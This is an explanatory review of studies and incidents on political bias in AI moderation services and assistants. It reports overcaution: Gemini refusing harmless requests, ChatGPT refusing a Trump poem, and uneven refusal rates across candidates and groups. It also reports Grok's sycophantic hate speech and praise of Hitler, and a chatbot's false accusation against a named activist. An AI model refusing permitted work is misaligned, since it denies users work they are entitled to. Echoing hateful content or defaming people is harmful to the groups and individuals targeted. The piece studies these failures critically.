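Implied hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a race. Another 8% to 15% of the misses referred to the group by an unusual name that the service didn't recognise. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered scores. The readers thought that 2% to 13% of the texts wrongly flagged according to the original labels were in fact hateful.

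These errors can affect creative writing with assistants. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which GPT models wrote 3,309 synopses for popular American television programmes, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged a substantial portion of them. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) covered nine identity groups and five moderation services, and found that the services wrongly suppressed identity-related speech more often than other speech.

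But *Lost in Moderation* reports error rates only for women, disabled people and ethnic, religious and sexual minorities. It doesn't give the rates for men, Christians or conservatives, which conservatives' complaint depends on.

### The same insult with a different target

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) tested whether OpenAI's moderation service scored the same insults differently depending on their target, a comparison conservatives were asking for. In January 2023 he combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insults, aimed all of them at each of 78 groups, and recorded each group's average hate score. Because only the target changed, the content of the insults can't explain the differences between groups.

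Insults to women scored higher than the same insults to men. Insults to liberals scored higher than insults to conservatives, and insults to Democrats higher than insults to Republicans. Insults to the left-wing group also scored higher in the other matched pairs, such as leftists and rightists. Disabled people, Black people and gay people were at the top of the full ranking, and Republicans and wealthy people were at the bottom. Rozado obtained similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

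The differences were statistically clear but not enormous. The target of the insult explained 7.8% of the variation in scores in the comparison of men and women, 6.6% for ideological groups and 2.4% for parties. Most of the variation came from the insults themselves.

Rozado concludes that the service often, but not always, protected the groups that the left considers disadvantaged. Poor people, the elderly and people with little education were exceptions, since they ranked fairly low. Several other positions in the ranking fit a shortcut better than they fit any political view:

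- "Blacks" came second and "African Americans" nineteenth, although the two names refer to much the same people.
- Non-disabled people came 23rd, above Native Americans, Chinese people and Christians. Hardly anyone thinks of them as vulnerable, so the word "disabled" probably raised the score.
- White people ranked just above Native Americans.

OpenAI's attempt to reduce bias may also have affected the ranking. Its training templates, such as "[subject] is selfish", closely resemble the sentences in this test. A group that OpenAI had put into those templates should score high, and a group it had left out should score lower. Markov and colleagues mention Latinos as one of the groups but don't publish a full list, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the ranking partly reflects which groups OpenAI chose to include. That would still be a fair complaint, though the gaps might be smaller in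 ordinary writing.

The results for political groups also raise the question of whether insulting them should count as hate. OpenAI defined hateful content as abuse of "specific chosen groups", and people need to be able to call a political party dishonest, so low scores for both parties are defensible. A gap between the parties is harder to defend. So is the gap between men and women, because OpenAI's current rules protect gender without specifying men or women.

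The test also leaves out acceptable speech. UnHerd (2022) had complained that OpenAI's policies stopped ChatGPT from stating politically inconvenient facts. A list of insults can't test that, because it contains no facts. It measures how strongly the filter protects each group from abuse, but not how often the filter blocks conservatives who are arguing in good faith.

### Later tests and language models as moderators

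Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a much larger test of the same kind. They wrote 958,500 hostile sentences about 125 groups, ranging from "All [group] are too sensitive" to calls for extermination, and scored them with seven systems. Three were specialised services from OpenAI, Mistral and Jigsaw. The other four were general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) that the researchers asked to rate each text for hate speech.

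| Kind of group | Average score across the seven systems |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 |
| Race | 0.79 |
| Gender | 0.77 |
| Religion | 0.74 |
| Disability | 0.72 |
| Class | 0.58 |
| Ideology | 0.56 |
| Education | 0.56 |

The broad order matches Rozado's, with insults to racial and sexual groups scoring well above insults to political, economic and educational ones, so that part of his result isn't limited to OpenAI or to early 2023. The same can't be said of the partisan gap, because Fasching and Lelkes included Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives among their groups but don't discuss any difference between the two sides.

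The scores discussed show no simple preference for the left. OpenAI's service gave hostile sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81, and the same sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.42. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because one is religious and the other is defined by a political label that people mostly apply to their opponents. But a filter that protected whatever progressives value would be unlikely to score the sentences about Christians higher.

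The researchers also tested friendly sentences, such as "All [group] are great people." Mistral's moderation service gave praise of blind people and of Republicans an average score above 0.1, so this kind of error doesn't only affect minorities. It gave praise of white nationalists more than 0.99, while OpenAI's service gave it 0.02, apparently because Mistral's service reacts to the group's name and OpenAI's to what the sentence says about the group.

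The systems disagreed just as sharply about friendly sentences containing slurs for Black people. Claude scored them between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service between 0.02 and 0.14. A site that used Claude would block Black users who had reclaimed a slur, while a site that used OpenAI's service would let through other users who hid an insult in praise. *xList-Hate* (2026) summarises other studies in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same text.

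General language models also differed from the specialised services in how they turned scores into decisions. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.63, whichever group the text was about. The general models' thresholds varied by group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, flagged nearly every sentence containing the worst slurs, however low the score. Auditing the scores alone would miss this difference. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may behave differently.

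A company that uses a general language model as its moderator can also change the model's standards, deliberately or not, through the prompt. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models adopt invented personas and take the Political Compass test. They then used the most politically extreme personas as moderators. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful. In larger models, personas agreed more with others from their own political camp and less with those from the opposing one. When the task directly concerned politics, the personas tended to defend their own side.

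*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier and smaller study by the same group, found no correlation between a persona's politics and its decisions about hateful memes. It covered only one model, so the newer result deserves more weight. Gianluca Demartini, one of the researchers, warns in a University of Queensland announcement (2026) that embedded biases could lead to unfair treatment of billions of users. The newer experiment supports a narrower claim better than it supports this warning, because the researchers introduced the political bias themselves. It shows that a prompt can make a moderator partisan without making it noticeably less accurate, so a company that checks only accuracy wouldn't notice.

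### Whether the two complaints conflict

Hartmann and colleagues and Rozado ran nearly the same experiment. Both changed only the name of the group in a sentence and compared the scores, and both found that names of minorities usually scored higher. Hartmann and colleagues treat the higher score as a bias against minorities because it gets harmless sentences about them blocked, while Rozado treats it as a bias in their favour because it gets more of the abuse against them blocked. Both can be true of the same classifier, as in the invented example of the two religions.

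To that extent the complaints share a cause, and better training should help with both. A classifier that took account of the whole sentence would rely less on the group's name. OpenAI's templates are encouraging because they reduced the bias and also improved accuracy. Similar templates that included insults aimed at men and Christians, along with harmless sentences about gay people and Muslims, ought to narrow both sets of gaps. Simply teaching a classifier to ignore group names would be worse, because the name of a group that attracts a lot of abuse is useful evidence, and without it the classifier would miss more of that abuse.

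Somebody has to decide whether contempt for Republicans, the rich or the "woke" is hate speech or ordinary politics, because better training can't settle which groups a rule should protect. Fasching and Lelkes' averages suggest that most companies have so far treated it more like politics. If they apply that decision equally to both parties, it favours neither, but people who mainly object to contempt for their politics will still get less protection than people who mainly object to contempt for their race.

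The complaints conflict directly over reclaimed slurs. Letting only members of a group use a word means treating identical sentences differently depending on who wrote them, and Rozado calls differential treatment of demographic groups a slippery slope. A moderation service that receives only the text cannot tell who wrote it, so it has to either block both friendly and hostile uses or allow both.

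## Comparisons of models before and after training

A base model and its instruct model learned from the same pre-training text, so if the instruct model gives more left-wing answers, post-training must have contributed to the difference. Comparing two companies' finished assistants is much less informative, because their training text, methods and filters all differ.

But post-training also teaches the model to answer questions, help users and get facts right, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of harmlessness. If $L$ is a model's position on a political scale, researchers observe only the total on the left of this equation:

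$$L_{\text{instruct}}-L_{\text{base}}=\Delta_{\text{answering}}+\Delta_{\text{helpful}}+\Delta_{\text{accurate}}+\Delta_{\text{harmless}}+\text{interactions}$$

The harmless term includes inoffensive defaults, but it also includes refusing to help someone build a bomb, which has little to do with offence. The total can be large whatever the size of the harmless term, even if that term is zero.

A questionnaire can also understate a base model's lean if the model answers some questions at random. Suppose a model leans −3 on some scale, but responds to the content of only 30% of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If the random answers average zero, the model will score −0.9. Training that only taught it to answer properly would move its score to −3, and researchers might conclude that the training had created the lean.

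### The first comparisons

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used survey questions from the Pew Research Center to compare base models with fine-tuned ones. According to the summary in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), base models tended to lean right and shifted left after fine-tuning.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 assistants and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The assistants leaned left on most of the tests, while the base models scored close to the centre. But the base models' scores were hard to distinguish from those that random answers would produce. About 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% of the assistants'. Software classified the answers, and when Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with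 it on 93% of the assistants' answers but only 56% of the base models'.

Rozado therefore called the base-model results inconclusive. He also said that a political lean learned from the pre-training text might appear only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is neutral.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 instruct models to vote in the American presidential election 100 times each. Sixteen chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump every time. The researchers also tested the base versions of three of the models.

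| Model | Votes for Biden: base | Votes for Biden: instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 100 | 100 |

Two of the three base models already preferred Biden. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first, so they may reflect the order of the names more than politics.

The researchers then asked the models open questions about the candidates' policies and used a word list to score how positive the answers were. On neutral questions, answers about Biden's policies scored 0.127 higher than answers about Trump's in the base models and 0.184 higher in their instruct versions, so about two-thirds of the final gap was present before post-training. On questions about the policies' negative effects, the gap was 0.012 in the base models and 0.117 in the instruct versions, so nearly all of that gap appeared during post-training.

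Caution may have contributed to that second result. Across all 18 instruct models, Potter and colleagues found a refusal rate of 36% for requests for the negative effects of Biden's policies, compared with 17% for Trump's. A model that has learned to avoid harsh statements could refuse to criticise anybody, but these models refused less often when the request was about Trump. Caution about vulnerable groups wouldn't directly explain the difference, because presidents aren't a vulnerable group.

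### From the centre to the strong Democrats

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tried to get more dependable answers from base models. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, and wrote two more versions of each. One reworded the statement and the other reversed its politics. They combined these with ten ways of asking, let the models answer in free text, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer agreed. Their score is

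$$\text{Bias}=\frac{B_{\text{right}}-B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

where $B$ is the share of answers that agree with one side's statements minus the share that disagree. It runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, which is sensible, since agreeing with both a statement and its opposite isn't a political position.

In all three open families tested (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), the base models scored around zero and the instruct models scored further left. But the base models' averages came from widely varying scores. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". The instruct version leaned left under the second wording. A base model's score near zero may therefore be an average of unstable answers rather than a settled position in the centre.

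*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* gives a clearer sense of the size of the shift because it placed three pairs of models on the same scale as American voters. The researchers asked each model the questions from the 2022 and 2024 election surveys five times in each of two answer orders. In all three pairs, the model was further left after training.

| Model family | Leftward shift, 2022 survey | Leftward shift, 2024 survey |
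|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Qwen moved nearly half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans, who were about 7.3 points apart on the 2022 scale. The three instruct models ended up around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. They were also near the strong Democrats in the 2024 survey.

Llama moved least because its base model already scored −1.73 in 2022, between the weak and the strong Democrats, and post-training added only one point. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* concludes that post-training introduces or substantially amplifies the lean, and in Llama it amplified a lean that was already there. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B, the largest base models in the voting experiment, also leaned towards the Democrat. Smaller base models may have the same lean but answer questions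 too poorly to show it, though three models are too few to establish such a pattern.

The researchers checked whether their base models were guessing. They dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model supported every proposal when "Support" came first and opposed every proposal when "Oppose" did. The remaining base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. But a model that supported every proposal regardless of order would also pass this check, and it would score near the middle if the survey contained similar numbers of left-wing and right-wing proposals.

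Post-training also made the models' positions more ideologically consistent. The researchers coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and calculated the variance, which is $1-m^2$, where $m$ is the average answer. The median voter had a variance of 0.79, equivalent to giving 73% of answers on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about 81%. The base models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the instruct models were about as consistent as the strong partisans.

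### Reward models that learned only facts

Testing reward models avoids the main weakness of tests on base models, because a reward model only scores text and doesn't have to answer questions. Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Three publicly available reward models all scored the left-wing statements higher on average. These models were trained on ordinary preference data, including Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers, so a preference for inoffensive text could explain the result.

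The researchers then trained new reward models on true and false statements, without training them to penalise offence. They used three sizes of a base model called Pythia and four collections of statements, covering school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very obvious facts. They removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the reward model still scored the left-wing statements higher.

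Training can therefore produce a left lean even when it contains nothing about harm, politeness or vulnerable groups, but this doesn't show that the lean in ChatGPT or Claude has the same cause.

The results by topic also fit the offence explanation badly. Each figure in the table is the average reward for right-wing statements minus the average for left-wing ones, calculated by adding the paper's overall effect to its separate effect for that topic. The two columns use different reward scales, so figures are comparable only within a column.

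| Topic | Ordinary preference data | True and false statements only |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The lean in the ordinary reward models was much larger on climate change and on infrastructure (−1.08), one of the least offensive political topics, than on LGBTQ+ rights and immigration. If reluctance to give offence had caused the lean, it should have been largest on those last two topics.

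Accuracy isn't a satisfying explanation either. A model that had learned to favour true statements should lean left on climate change, where the science supports one side. But this wouldn't obviously make it lean further left on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, or favour right-wing statements on the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues also tested whether false statements and right-wing statements shared superficial features of style, such as the word "not", by training a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. Such features could explain the result for the very obvious facts but not for the other three collections.

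The lean may instead have come from Pythia's pre-training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated that the Pile, Pythia's training data, contains 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A model trained on it could have learned to associate left-wing positions with sources that are usually accurate. Or GPT-3.5, which leaned left itself, may have written better left-wing statements than right-wing ones. Rewriting the pairs with a right-leaning model would test this second explanation.

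### Balanced text from a model that leans left

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, examined what post-training did inside Llama 3.1 8B. As the model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in this space that separates Republican text from Democratic text. If $h$ is the list of numbers for a prompt and $\hat{\omega}$ is the direction, the prompt's partisan score is

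$$s=h\cdot\hat{\omega}$$

with higher scores on the Republican side.

Tam gave the base and instruct models the same 84 sentence openings. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 and the instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39, so post-training narrowed the range more than fourfold. The standard deviation, which uses all 84 scores rather than only the two most extreme, also fell more than threefold.

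The text changed in a similar way. The base model could be partisan in either direction. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The instruct model described Medicare for All neutrally and summarised arguments about abortion. According to Tam, its answers to all the political prompts were balanced.

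This seems to conflict with the finding that post-training moves models to the left. Tam's explanation is that the model's forced choices happen to match what the questionnaires count as left-wing.

Narrowing the spread of a model's preferences can make it show a stronger lean on a questionnaire. Suppose a model's preference for the right-wing answer follows a bell curve across questions, with an average of −0.2, and the model must choose a side and always picks the one it prefers. If the standard deviation is 1, it will choose the left-wing answer 58% of the time. If training reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 but doesn't change the average, the share rises to 79%, even though the model now has weaker preferences on most questions and may well write more balanced text.

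This would also explain why the instruct models in the voter survey gave more consistent answers than their base versions. Tam's scores can't confirm it, because the instruct model's average was slightly on the Republican side. She attributes most of that offset to the tweets used in her analysis and much of the rest to the formal style the model had learned.

Forced choice can't fully explain the left lean, because Faulborn and colleagues found one in instruct models that answered in free text. However, they asked the models to respond to a political claim, which invites agreement or disagreement more than an unfinished sentence does. A tendency to avoid upsetting people could easily produce the balanced text that Tam observed, while the left-wing choices might have a different cause.

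Tam's study covers one small model from 2024. She also took the direction from the instruct model, and she warns that the base model's scores along it may not have the same partisan meaning. The fourfold narrowing could therefore partly result from applying the instruct model's direction to the base model. Finding a separate direction for the base model would help to settle this.

Post-training evidently didn't erase the model's information about partisanship, since researchers in the earlier work made the instruct model write partisan text by shifting its internal numbers along the same direction.

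### Which stage of training changes the answers

Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when its answers change. OLMo 3 is especially useful because its developers have also published the training data. Ceron and colleagues tested its 7-billion-parameter version with 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, presenting each one 2,160 times in different forms. At every stage, including the base model, the answers favoured more welfare spending and environmental protection and opposed restrictions on migration. The stages differed only in how strongly the answers leaned this way, and the base model took no clear position on two of the eight policy areas.

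The training data leaned left too. The main pre-training collection had 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 6.3 in the example answers and 4.5 in the preference data. Post-training could have strengthened a lean that the base model already had. The example answers took a significantly stronger left-wing position than the pre-training text in five policy areas. Two of these, migration and socially liberal policies, are subjects on which an answer could hurt a group of people. That is much less likely with the other three, which were welfare, foreign policy and the environment.

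Across the eight policy areas, the OLMo models' positions correlated with those in the data at 0.91 to 0.96. This is weak evidence that the data shaped the models' politics, because all the collections lean the same way on the same issues, and a model's positions would probably correlate even with collections it wasn't trained on. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's politics and its post-training data. That test was also weak, because it compared positions on 32 Supreme Court cases and found relevant documents for only 15 of them in one collection and 10 in the other.

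*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about causes because the researchers did the training themselves. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on different data and checked the models' answers to 550 questions about values during training. Of the two collections of example answers, WildChat consisted of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consisted of machine-written instructions and answers.

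After training on WildChat, a small Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often. The same model trained on Alpaca became hardly any more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. WildChat's answers were mostly neutral and Alpaca's mostly supportive, so the model was copying its examples. A developer who trains a model on another assistant's answers can therefore give it that assistant's defaults without writing a rule about offence.

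The researchers next trained the models on preference data and report that this changed the models' positions very little. Positions on abortion did stay about the same after training on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. But after training on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, support for climate action rose by 20 to 27 points under two of three training methods and by only one point under the third.

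Bhatia and colleagues think preference data usually have little effect because the better and worse answers in a pair tend to differ in style but seldom in their position on an issue. When they built pairs that took opposite positions and always marked the supportive answer as better, one method raised support for immigration by 53 points and another had no effect.

Preference training can still change other attitudes. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. A model with no preference should assign equal probability to heads and tails. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct did so as a base model and after learning from example answers. After preference training, it assigned a higher probability to whichever result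 led to the harmless task.

OLMo's political positions, by contrast, were already visible in the base model. If both results hold for the same model, its political lean came before its preference for harmless tasks, so that preference can't have caused the lean. But Ceron and colleagues tested a smaller version, and Nguyen's test concerns what the model predicts a user will write. The model might have learned to refuse harmful requests at an earlier stage without this changing the coin result in Nguyen's test.

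### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary only the harmlessness training and then measure a model's political leanings. *Aligning to What?* comes close, since it compared versions of a model trained on several preference datasets, including one about safety, but it measured bias related to African American English rather than political leanings (*Aligning to What?*, 2025).

 

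*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) measures political values and harmfulness, but as separate tasks. It also describes a suitable source of training data, PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains pairs of answers labeled separately for helpfulness and harmfulness.

The missing experiment would first teach a base model to answer questions, using examples without refusals, safety warnings or politics, so that every later version would be equally able to complete a questionnaire. The researchers would then train four copies on the same pairs of answers, changing only which answer counts as better. The first copy would learn to prefer the more helpful answer, the second the less harmful one, and the third the better answer on a combination of the two. The fourth would get random labels, to show what further training does by itself.

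With invented scores, where negative numbers mean left, the results might look like this:

| | Without harmlessness labels | With harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without helpfulness labels | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| With helpfulness labels | −1.6 | −2.0 |

Adding harmlessness shifts the model's score by −0.2 in the first row and −0.4 in the second, an average of −0.3. Adding helpfulness shifts it by −0.9 on average. If the base model had scored zero, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a shift of −2.0, and critics could have blamed all of it on harmlessness.

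Researchers would also need to sort the harmlessness pairs, because only those about insults, slurs and demeaning remarks test an inoffensive default. They should train a separate copy of the model on the pairs about weapons or fraud. They could then have liberal and conservative raters label the same insults and train a copy on each set of labels. If only the liberal labels moved the model left, the cause would be the raters' view of who needs protection, which a company could change without giving up the default.

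Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers had the larger effect, so a second round should add polite refusals and warnings to the examples given to some copies but not others. The tests should include open questions and mirrored requests as well as a survey, and cover tariffs as well as immigration. If inoffensive defaults cause a political lean, it should appear mainly in the copies trained to avoid insults.

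Academic groups can already train models of up to 8 billion parameters in this way, although the results might not carry over to much larger assistants trained on private data. A first step that needs no new training would be to test existing models. Nguyen also tested OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same kinds of training stage but never developed a preference for the harmless task. Its preference data rewarded good reasoning, while the preference data for the Instruct model compared chat answers. Giving both models the same political questions after each stage would show whether the Instruct model, which came to prefer harmless tasks, also moved further left.

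## Incidents and complaints from several sides

Companies sometimes change an assistant's defaults and learn from public complaints what the change did. These episodes are not controlled experiments, but developers have often said afterwards what they think went wrong.

### ChatGPT's poems about Trump and Biden

In early 2023, a Twitter user asked ChatGPT for a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes and then for one about Joe Biden's. ChatGPT wrote only the second. The user's tweet about this had 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. Guynn (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* that ChatGPT said it wasn't programmed to produce content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature", yet it called Biden "a leader with a heart so true". AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that an editor repeated the test on 31 January.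 ChatGPT again wrote only the poem about Biden, but this time it said that glorifying certain people was inappropriate.

People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule about Trump and that they didn't know why ChatGPT refused. Semafor suggested that raters had marked down inflammatory answers of every kind. Because so much online writing about Trump is abusive, the model may have learned to associate his name with inflammatory text, much as some classifiers do with the word "gay". If so, an inoffensive default produced a political difference that nobody intended. But raters who disliked Trump could have produced the same result, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the raters' bias was the kind that made him most nervous.

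OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) about two weeks after the tweet. It included part of its instructions to raters, who were told not to favour any political group. OpenAI called any remaining biases "bugs, not features" and promised clearer instructions about controversial figures and more ways for users to customise ChatGPT.

Brookings' *The politics of AI* reproduced the difference in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write a poem about Trump. OpenAI may have fixed the fault, or the answer may have varied by chance, as some other answers did in Brookings' tests. Brookings also asked whether each man was a good president. ChatGPT began both answers by claiming neutrality but then listed notable accomplishments only for Biden, a difference that a count of refusals would have missed.

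### Gemini's images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope, Asian Vikings and nonwhite soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Shellenberger writes in *Anti-Religious “Effective Altruism” Behind AI’s Persistent And Pervasive Left-Wing Bias* that Gemini also refused to make images of white people.

Google attributed Gemini's image generation errors to two faults (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

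Only the second fault is strictly an inoffensive default. The first was an attempt to include people, and it could have disadvantaged white people even without an instruction to do so. If the underlying image model mostly drew white people when a request didn't mention race, any push for variety would mainly have replaced white people with others. Raghavan says Google didn't want Gemini to refuse images of any group, but he doesn't explain why its caution would have affected requests for white people in particular.

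Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on the problem. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024). The right's complaint was well founded in this case. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a White House executive order from July 2025, cites the images. The images are weaker evidence about Gemini's written answers, because Google had built the image feature separately on the Imagen 2 model.

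### Complaints from gay and transgender groups

GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns on how media and technology companies treat LGBTQ people, objects both to what AI systems block and to what they allow. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) says that moderation systems struggle to tell hate speech from reclaimed words, humour and satire. It cites a 2024 article by the journalist Sophia Chen reporting that safety filters had disproportionately removed LGBTQ content. Some users now change their spelling or vocabulary to get past the filters. The word lists used to clean training text can also remove information about sexual health.

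But GLAAD also cites a UNESCO study in which Meta's Llama 2 generated negative content about gay people in about 70% of instances, so removing the filters alone would not satisfy GLAAD. In a survey it quotes, 71% of LGBTQ adults in the United States worried about bias in AI moderation, and 65% thought better moderation tools could help protect them.

GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes that "neutrality is no longer an option" and objects to training data that present equal rights as "controversial". The disagreement is over which questions an assistant should treat as open, and it became public when Meta tried to make Llama less left-wing.

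### Meta, Llama 4 and Robby Starbuck

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) said that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects, and blamed the text available on the internet. Meta wanted Llama to explain both sides of contentious issues without passing judgement. It reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, that it gave answers with a strong political lean half as often, and that unequal refusals had fallen below 1%. In a later test by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, however, Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives far more often than liberals.

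The announcement led GLAAD to run its own tests. One Llama 4 response to a user looking for therapeutic approaches included conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, as something "some individuals explore". It also recommended several providers, though it described the practice as controversial, according to Gay Sonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025). In Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), GLAAD called this "both-sidesism" that equates junk science with established research, and noted that all major medical and psychological organisations have condemned the practice.

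GLAAD's objection is strong because the user apparently wanted to know what treatments to consider. Whether conversion therapy works is a question of evidence, and calling it controversial understates how one-sided medical opinion is. Presenting both sides would be reasonable on the political question of whether governments should ban it. The answer doesn't show that Meta's new approach caused it. To establish that, someone would have to ask Llama 3.3 the same question and compare the replies.

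Other critics objected to Meta's priorities. 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* pointed out that Meta had singled out left-wing bias, although researchers have mostly documented discrimination against minorities. Jesse Dodge told Axios that refusals are an important part of a usable model and that he didn't know why Meta would advertise having fewer. His team had found that a blocklist removed harmless documents about gay people, but this doesn't contradict his view of refusals, because a filter can remove the wrong things without every refusal being a mistake.

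The dispute grew in August 2025, when Meta made the conservative activist Robby Starbuck an adviser on preventing political bias in its AI. Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, as Duffy reported for CNN. The advisory role was part of the settlement. The chatbot had also called him a white nationalist, according to his complaint, which Legal Reader summarises. In a joint statement, he and Meta said the company had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy and in reducing political bias.

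Starbuck's lawsuit concerned false statements about him, which a model can make about anybody. They would be evidence of political bias only if the chatbot invented such accusations more often about conservatives. The British magazine Attitude reported that LGBTQ groups criticised the appointment. In Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, Starbuck said his aims were fairness and high-quality training materials. Whether he or his critics were right depends on how Meta's answers changed after the appointment.

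Some critics think the pressure comes from the government. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called Meta's change a "blatant ideological play" to please the Trump administration. The later executive order gives such critics more reason to worry, because it lists "transgenderism" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with biased AI. A company that wants federal contracts could decide it is safest to treat those subjects with suspicion.

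Doubts about federal intervention also come from outside the left. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026) called the premise speculative in *Chilling Political Dissent*, published by the centre-right American Enterprise Institute.

### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI went further than Meta by instructing its model to be less guarded. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, it added an instruction to Grok's public system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Another instruction was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

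On 8 July, Grok replied to users on the social network X about an account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and it later defended that choice by describing the methods of the Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

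Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a fuller explanation a few days later. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update late on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI had tested variations of the instructions to find out which ones caused the behaviour. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it blamed:

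- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

Only the first of these lines removes an inoffensive default. The other two encourage Grok to match the people it is talking to, and xAI said they had led it to reinforce hate speech already in a conversation. Sycophancy could therefore explain much of what happened. In its statement, xAI didn't report how Grok behaved with each line on its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the first would have done any harm without the others.

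The first line also isn't neutral about whom to offend, since it names people who are politically correct, which in practice mostly means people on the left. An instruction to be equally blunt with everybody would have been a fairer test of what happens when a company drops the default. The case does show that a few sentences can undo much of what post-training taught a model about hateful content, but not that every less cautious assistant will praise Hitler.

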